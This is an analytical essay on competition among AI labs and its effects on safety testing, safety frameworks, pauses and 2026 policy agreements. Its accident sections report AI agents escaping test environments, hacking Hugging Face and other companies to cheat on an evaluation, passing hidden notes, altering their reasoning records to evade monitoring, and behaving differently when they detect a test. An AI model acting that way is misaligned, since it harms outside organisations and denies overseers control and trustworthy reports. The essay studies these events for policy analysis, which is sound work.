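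Rivalry with China also explains only part of the race. It does not explain why OpenAI rearranged its work after a Google release, or why one American lab's price cut follows another's. Its main effect may be on the US government, which has largely resisted binding rules. Fear of China gives the government one reason not to impose a common rule on American labs, and the economy gives it another. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would hurt far more than a few companies.

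### Platform competition or a decisive prize

Two explanations could account for most of this behaviour. The first is that the labs are in ordinary competition to own a platform, as companies once were with search engines and smartphones. They spend heavily in advance because the market is large and customers prefer the best product. The second is that they hurry because they believe whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage that no rival could later undo.

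The size of the market makes the first explanation more plausible than the talk of superintelligence might suggest. Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value worldwide in 2025, as Cabot Wealth reports. AI sales worth 1% of that would bring in $400 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic has committed to spend in total by the end of 2030. In a market that large, several labs could each earn enormous profits. However, Cabot Wealth finds the examples of customer success in Anthropic's prospectus unimpressive outside software, cybersecurity and the life sciences.

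The belief that the race has a decisive prize explains better than ordinary profit why people would build something they think might kill everyone. Profit looks small against such a danger, unless a founder expects rivals to take the same risk anyway. Both motives can also exist in one company. An investor may want a share of the software market while the founders think they are deciding humanity's future, and both will support buying more chips.

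The most useful data for telling the explanations apart could come from inside the labs, showing how each one splits its computing power between research and serving customers, and how that split changes when sales disappoint. A company fighting for a platform should cut research that promises no product soon, whereas one that believes in a decisive prize should protect it. OpenAI's split after its revenue stalled at the end of 2026 would be one test. Its "code red" a year earlier fits the platform explanation, because it moved staff to its main product.

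It would also help to know how long labs keep their best models to themselves. The leading lab changes about every seven weeks, so a lab that wants customers should release a better model quickly. A lab that wants to reach AGI first might keep the model for its own researchers so that rivals could not copy it. OpenAI had an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 in September 2026, but caution can also delay a release. Records of how a lab used its unreleased model would distinguish caution from a wish to reach AGI first, because a lab that held the model back only out of caution would not be using it at full speed to build the next one.

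## The record of releases, safety testing and accidents

A lab under pressure to hurry can still finish its tests, so we have to look at particular launches, rules and accidents to find out whether competition has made labs less careful. Much of what the public knows about the launches comes from employees who talked to journalists, usually anonymously.

### Launches from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red". In January 2023 the New York Times described internal slides in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google also set up a fast track to get products past the staff who reviewed them. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to the public in March. In April the New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch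 of a chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director then changed the document they had written. She told the newspaper she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had left out.

This launch provides better evidence than any other that a rival's product made a lab less careful, because Google planned to accept more risk just after a competitor had surprised it. But the risk was mostly of false or offensive answers, and Google might have been stricter about a model that could kill people.

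OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressed to fit the safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests but that the timing was squeezed, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. On this account, the launch date compressed the tests, but the only evidence that OpenAI chose it to upstage Google is that the two events were a day apart. A company with no rivals can also set a launch date and refuse to move it.

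In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but less than a week for some newer models. One tester called the change reckless and thought the company should be getting more cautious.

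OpenAI pointed reporters to the new version of its safety framework, which it published four days after the Financial Times story. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a tested model may not need six months of testing. But according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. Faster tests would explain the shorter time but not the loss of thoroughness. The summaries of the story all mention competition as background, but none describes a manager who shortened a test because of a rival.

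Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and known risks. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. If that is true, only the documentation was late. Outsiders could not check the claim when the model was released, but the delay does not show that Google shortened its tests, whether because of competition or for another reason.

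### Testing in 2026

It is hard to tell whether testing has got shorter since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of labs' safety practices, has 37 indicators, but none measures how long testing lasts.

A more precise claim circulating online is that labs cut evaluation times by 40 to 60% after ChatGPT's release. *Racing Dynamics*, a machine-compiled page, attributes the figure to RAND, an American research organisation. The RAND report discussed on that page, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), is a work of game theory and contains no measurement of testing times. A table on the page gives reductions of 68 to 87%, which does not match the page's headline figure. No primary source for the 40 to 60% figure could be traced, so it should not be treated as evidence.

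The number of days spent on testing may also matter less than it did. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators now have to guess how a model that detects it is being watched would behave when it isn't. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, another month of the same tests adds little. Axios also reports that outside testing still depends on the labs' voluntary cooperation.

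Safety documentation is becoming a legal matter as well as a voluntary one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legal requirements make it harder for a lab to delay its documentation when a rival is about to launch, though a report published on time can still describe limited testing.

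Labs have also held products back. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic waited until June to release a successor, Fable 5, to the public, with added safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, labs themselves judged some models in this period too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic gave up some sales for safety, at least for a while. The delay counts against the idea that competition always forces a lab to release whatever it has, but it is consistent with the 2013 race model if Anthropic was well ahead at the time.

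### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The labs describe in their safety frameworks what would make them less careful. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three labs' policies each set conditions for halting development and deployment if the lab's precautions could not manage the risks. Later versions of the policies made more allowance for what competitors do.

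OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two danger levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a "Critical" model needs them during development too. But OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

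OpenAI presents this as a response to changes at the frontier, apparently because a safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A model by Abraham and colleagues helps explain both the logic of this reasoning and its weakness. The model has two countries, though it works as well for labs. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either speeds up by neglecting precautions, both suffer an expected harm c. A cautious player has an even chance of winning against a cautious rival but only a chance x, below one half, against a hasty one.

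A player that speeds up against a cautious rival then gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from a better chance at the prize, but loses c. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 3, a player stays cautious as long as its rival does. If the rival has already sped up, c cancels out, as the loss from a catastrophe does in Tan's model, and the player speeds up too. A lab in this position would want a rule like OpenAI's, which has it stay careful as long as others do but leaves it free to change if they stop.

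The weak point is the assumption that a second careless player adds no harm. Abraham and colleagues say the game would change if it did. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to cover this case, but several labs could each meet it and still do damage together. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% chance of some disaster, and each later relaxation by another lab adds one percentage point. If five labs each relaxed because they considered one point negligible, the chance would rise to 15%.

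If every lab kept to such a clause, each would have to stay safer than the lab it was reacting to, so none could undercut the others. Standards could still fall almost to those of the most careless lab. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, was among the critics of the clause in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* discusses the change alongside the reports of shorter testing, but their timing does not show that they had the same cause.

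In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. CNN attributed the change to the company's wish for more freedom to grow.

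As in Armstrong and colleagues' game, the lab's caution depends on its lead. It may seldom have enough of a lead, because leads on Epoch AI's index have typically lasted only about seven weeks. Anthropic can reasonably reply that stopping alone would let less careful labs overtake it, though in Gan's model a pause by just one lab still lowers the risk considerably.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

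Labs can make similar moves without reacting to each other. The same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, and the Pentagon's money is an obvious alternative explanation for that. The link to competition is explicit in the pause pledges. OpenAI's rule includes a rival's conduct as a condition, and Anthropic's, as Semafor describes it, includes the company's lead over a rival. These rules are good evidence that competition affects the labs' safety decisions, but not that a lab has yet released a dangerous model because of them.

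### The accidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems during tests. In the best-known case, made public in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They had also breached a second company. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. In September, OpenAI reported another escape and paused training (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

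The explanations mostly concern missing safeguards and poor monitoring. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and filters it applies to the public versions. Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adds that Anthropic had set up the evaluations incorrectly.

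Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents attacked because they were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. METR, which published a brief independent investigation in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a secondary aim. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good score by means nobody had authorised.

None of these explanations includes haste as a cause. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that switching off safeguards against cyberattacks and "not doing enough red teaming" were potentially factors in some of the incidents. Red teaming means having people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Haste could be the reason for doing too little of it, but Gioino notes that Chan did not point to a specific case.

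The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in The Korea Times that safety becomes secondary as speed becomes the priority, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. In his account, researchers disabled safeguards to measure what the models could do, inside an environment that was supposed to contain them. But he blames the breach on human error and hubris, and mentions no rushed decision.

Even a lab with no competitors would have a reason to run the same test, because testing a model that refuses to attack anything shows little about how well it could attack. It is more useful to ask why the containment and monitoring were too weak. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the break-in, so a rush in the final week cannot explain the failure. But the company might have missed the notes for that long if it had put too few people on monitoring because it wanted them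 to build products. To check this, we would need to know who had asked for better monitoring and what answer they got.

The lack of any mention of haste is also weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the public account comes from the companies, which have legal and commercial reasons to describe a fault in the set-up rather than a decision to save time. Outside investigators may also have missed something. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said some of the agents tried to hide what they had done by changing the records of their own reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

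### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute had collected the evidence for its latest index by 3 June 2026, before these accidents became public. It asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "existential safety", which covers a lab's preparations for AI that could match or exceed people. The experts graded against fixed standards. Each decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and not every expert graded every area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

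| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. These changes may overstate any race to the bottom, because small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, missing the higher grade by 0.02 points. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct hadn't changed.

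The three companies at the top of the ranking are also among the leaders in capability, while the three that failed have mostly been behind them, so the least careful labs do not appear to be winning. The grades are consistent with some versions of the 2013 game, in which weaker teams take more risks. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that rich companies can afford large safety teams and people to write about them.

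The index measures what companies disclose better than what they do. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify the companies' claims and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot assess, for instance, how much labs spend protecting their models from theft. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh, did not answer this time. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab could reject that statement and still test its models carefully. However, these are only two of 37 indicators, and removing them would do little to improve the position of a company that scored 0.65.

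### What a causal test would need

Drug regulation offers a precedent for studying whether deadlines affect safety. A 1992 American law tied extra funding for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to faster reviews of new drugs. The agency must now examine 90% of applications within 10 months, or six for priority drugs. In a study described by Prescrire, Daniel Carpenter and other university researchers found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems after they went on sale, though FDA staff disputed the data. The study's design is attractive because the law sets the deadline without regard to how dangerous a particular drug is.

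For AI, a rival's surprise launch could serve as the deadline. Researchers would compare models a lab was testing when a rival unexpectedly launched a better one with models the same lab tested in quieter periods. To see whether the lab brought its release forward or dropped tests, they would need the release date and list of tests it had planned before the rival's launch. They would also have to allow for the size of each update. A minor revision needs less testing than a new model, and labs may respond to a rival's launch with minor revisions because those are ready sooner.

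Counting accidents would take too long to show whether rushed launches are less safe. If 30% of rushed launches and 15% of unhurried ones had a serious fault, researchers would need about 120 launches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. That is far more than the 17 changes of lead on Epoch's index. Researchers could learn much more from a small number of launches by studying hours of testing, dropped tests and overruled warnings, which are more common than disasters.

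Fewer hours of testing would still not prove that models are less safe, since automated tests may do more in a day than people used to do in a month. Researchers could check this by planting known faults in a model and giving it to two groups of testers, one with a week and the other with several months. If both groups found the same faults, OpenAI's explanation for its shorter tests would be much more credible.

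New laws could also help show whether rivalry shortens testing. If it does, a rule that binds every lab should lengthen testing most at the labs with the closest competitors. If labs were already testing as much as they thought necessary, the closeness of their rivals should make no difference to the rule's effect. Researchers would have to start recording testing times before the rule took effect, using data that only the labs can supply. The labs also hold the most direct evidence, which is managers' messages explaining why they moved a launch date or cancelled a test.

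## The pauses and agreements of 2026

The labs' oldest promise to hold back is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, in which the company committed to helping a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI instead of competing with it. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking this clause.

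The clause is hard to invoke between close rivals, because they can each expect to come first. It applies only if the other project would build AGI before OpenAI. By 2026 Anthropic looked like a possible candidate, since its founders had left OpenAI over safety and its models were about as good. But having models of similar quality also gave OpenAI grounds to think it would get there first.

Several labs held something back in 2026, some after an accident and some by choice, even though under the strictest form of the incentive claim no lab would slow down unless its rivals had to as well.

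| When | Lab | What it held back | For how long | Why | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks (its largest planned run waited until 28 August) | Accident: its agents broke into Hugging Face | SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Followed accidents in which its models hacked three companies | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
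| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Not stated | Chosen, over safety and security concerns | Unclear without dates |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | Accident: a research model reached the internet | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in internal safety tests | Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
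| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Chosen in advance | Google released the last of those four models, Gemini 4 Neon |

### Pauses after accidents

The closest thing to a joint slowdown came in August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date its largest run restarted. Anthropic described its own pause at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But each company was dealing with its own accidents, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

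An accident gives a lab reason to stop even if its leaders don't care about human extinction. If its agents have just broken into another company, they could do it again in the next test, and customers, courts and regulators would notice. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a lab would give up part of its lead to reduce a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The pauses also ended quickly. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, as well as badly configured services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems before restarting.

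Outsiders could not fully confirm that OpenAI's defences were sound. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under control, had reviewed the company's systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several other weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

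Rivals continued to launch or announce new models. 9to5Mac reported SpaceXAI's launch in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (August 2026). Anthropic launched its new model two days into OpenAI's September pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced its own the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

### Holding back a release

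OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The tests found the problem before any public failure, and OpenAI gave up some sales by acting on them. The loss may have been small, since OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on the market by the end of November.

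Mark Zuckerberg drew a different lesson from Meta's delay. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, using Meta's own caution as an example. A lab that holds back a product when it finds a fault is some evidence for his view. But voluntary caution doesn't protect against faults that a lab misses, or against a lab that releases a product it knows is faulty.

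Withholding a product also doesn't restrict research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce the danger from criminals who misuse a model, but it would do much less about a model that helps build its successor inside the lab. The lab could even do more research with the chips it would have used for customers.

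### A delay that no accident forced

Anthropic's decision in November is the best evidence against the strict prediction. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anyone who copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model. Dario Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause of the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to a hostile account, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

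Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is reasonable, since a lab typically keeps the top place on Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2% of its workforce, though probably a larger share of its researchers.

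The delay may still set progress back by less than six weeks. Chips that aren't pretraining a new model can serve customers or improve an existing model, and researchers can use the time to prepare a better run. Anthropic could also afford to wait. It announced the delay within two weeks of a record share sale, and a lab short of cash might have decided differently. The delay contradicts the strict prediction but fits a milder one, that a lab acting alone will slow down only briefly and only when it can afford to. Some of the models allow for a lab slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader gains by doing so if the hazard is high enough.

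Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models in about five weeks. It must have trained them before it knew of Anthropic's delay, so the releases don't show that it took advantage of Anthropic's restraint. Its plans for early 2027 would be better evidence.

### The case for slowing down together

In July 2026 staff at the labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei (2026), the head of a lab, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, still needs people today. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause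 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. He believed an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

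By pacing he did not mean a halt to training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

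The first step is meant to make the others possible, since labs that cannot check on one another have little reason to keep a promise to go slowly. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would not lose its lead because of a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging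 for someone to slow the AI race*.

This agreement did not commit anyone to a particular speed. Altman's concrete promise covered only the evaluators, and Musk made none. Martin thought the labs saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Anthropic's delay two months later is partly inconsistent with his view.

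### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into proposals for American law. Labs would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every lab. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, highly capable model to help build later ones.

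Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. A fixed wait could work this way because it lengthens the development cycle by a larger percentage as AI improves itself faster. If a lab takes four months to build each generation of models with help from the last, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by 75%. If automation later cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by 300%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

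Anthropic has chosen a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, with safety work exempt. InfoCom describes this as a planned trial, while Freedom Bunker reports it as a rule already in force. The wait adds about 12% to a four-month cycle. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the incentive claim well, because a lab that slows down alone has reason to keep its own wait short and ask for a longer one that binds everybody.

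Others want a complete stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because a refusal would mean that he is driven by the wish to have the technology as well as by the fear of rivals.

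### Why the labs cannot simply make a deal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a court could treat a pacing agreement as a promise among competitors to restrict output. If the court decides that restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, it will condemn the agreement without considering its possible benefits. If the limit is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court will weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Which test the court applies will usually decide the case.

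Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The labs would have to argue similarly that competition makes their product unsafe.

Holland & Knight's lawyers think a court would view labs more favorably if they jointly invested in safety research but each set its own timetable. But such an agreement would leave out a shared timetable, which matters most for pacing. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. Amodei accepts that some agreements would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

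The law doesn't prevent a lab from slowing down alone or letting evaluators in, and Congress could impose the same limit on every lab. The law therefore helps explain why labs haven't slowed down together, but it doesn't excuse a lab's failure to take its own precautions.

### Protection, standards and marketing

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that labs can slow down without anyone's approval, and that requests for government intervention are really requests for protection from competition. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports his view alongside Amodei's reply that, without a waiver, the authorities could treat even a voluntary collective slowdown as collusion. Sacks is right that a single lab can slow down on its own, as Anthropic later demonstrated, but Amodei's objection holds when several labs act together.

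Whether the rules would protect the leaders depends on their design. A large company can pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than a new one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle newcomers for this reason. A cap on every company's speed would also protect the leaders, because nobody could speed up to catch them. But a waiting period that covered only frontier models would slow the leaders first and give their followers time to close the gap. Small firms that build products on other companies' models might hardly be affected. Firms about to reach the frontier would be most exposed, because they would have a leader's costs but not yet its revenue.

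Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller lab Cohere, asks why a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies should set the rules for the whole world. His objection is strongest against voluntary standards, which the big labs would write. Amodei replies that laws take time and the labs should start on standards in parallel. Under his later proposal, elected legislators would make the rules, though they would still need the labs' expertise. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to that proposal too, because officials who can switch off AI could abuse that power. He complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control them.

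Other critics regard the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could destroy the world implies that it is very powerful. The article in Hindustan Times counters that the warnings have grown louder as the risk has grown. AI stocks fell after the September calls, so the warnings initially failed as advertising to investors, but Anthropic's record listing two months later shows that they didn't deter investors for long.

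A lab's lobbying is a better indication of what it wants than its speeches. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. A company might reasonably oppose a badly drafted state law, but if it also opposed a good national one, its calls for a common rule would be hard to believe.

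### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

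The one-page Accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

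These measures target the kind of failure that led to the summer's accidents, but none limits how fast a company may advance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei welcomed it but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary promises.

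Trump had already refused to back a slowdown. He said only China would gain from one and the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. With the government opposed, the labs were unlikely to get the antitrust waiver or the binding limit that a joint slowdown would need.

### Six evaluators among thousands of staff

The commitment to evaluators produced results sooner. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR the kind of access its employees have. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information,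 such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Evaluators inside a lab can see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened during development, long before release. Apollo Research sells such testing and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument. Embedded evaluators could also confirm that Anthropic has put off its pretraining run, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

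The team is small, with six evaluators, or one per nearly 900 Anthropic employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls the six a pilot and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The blogger thezvi thinks the labs have not fully given evaluators the access employees have, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

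Another concern is whether the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying a second evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If so, that would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, but the managers who run the contract might still be reluctant to lose it.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two governments had still not settled the details of the channel.

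The next day Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them. Thorbecke called the military agreement the lowest imaginable bar.

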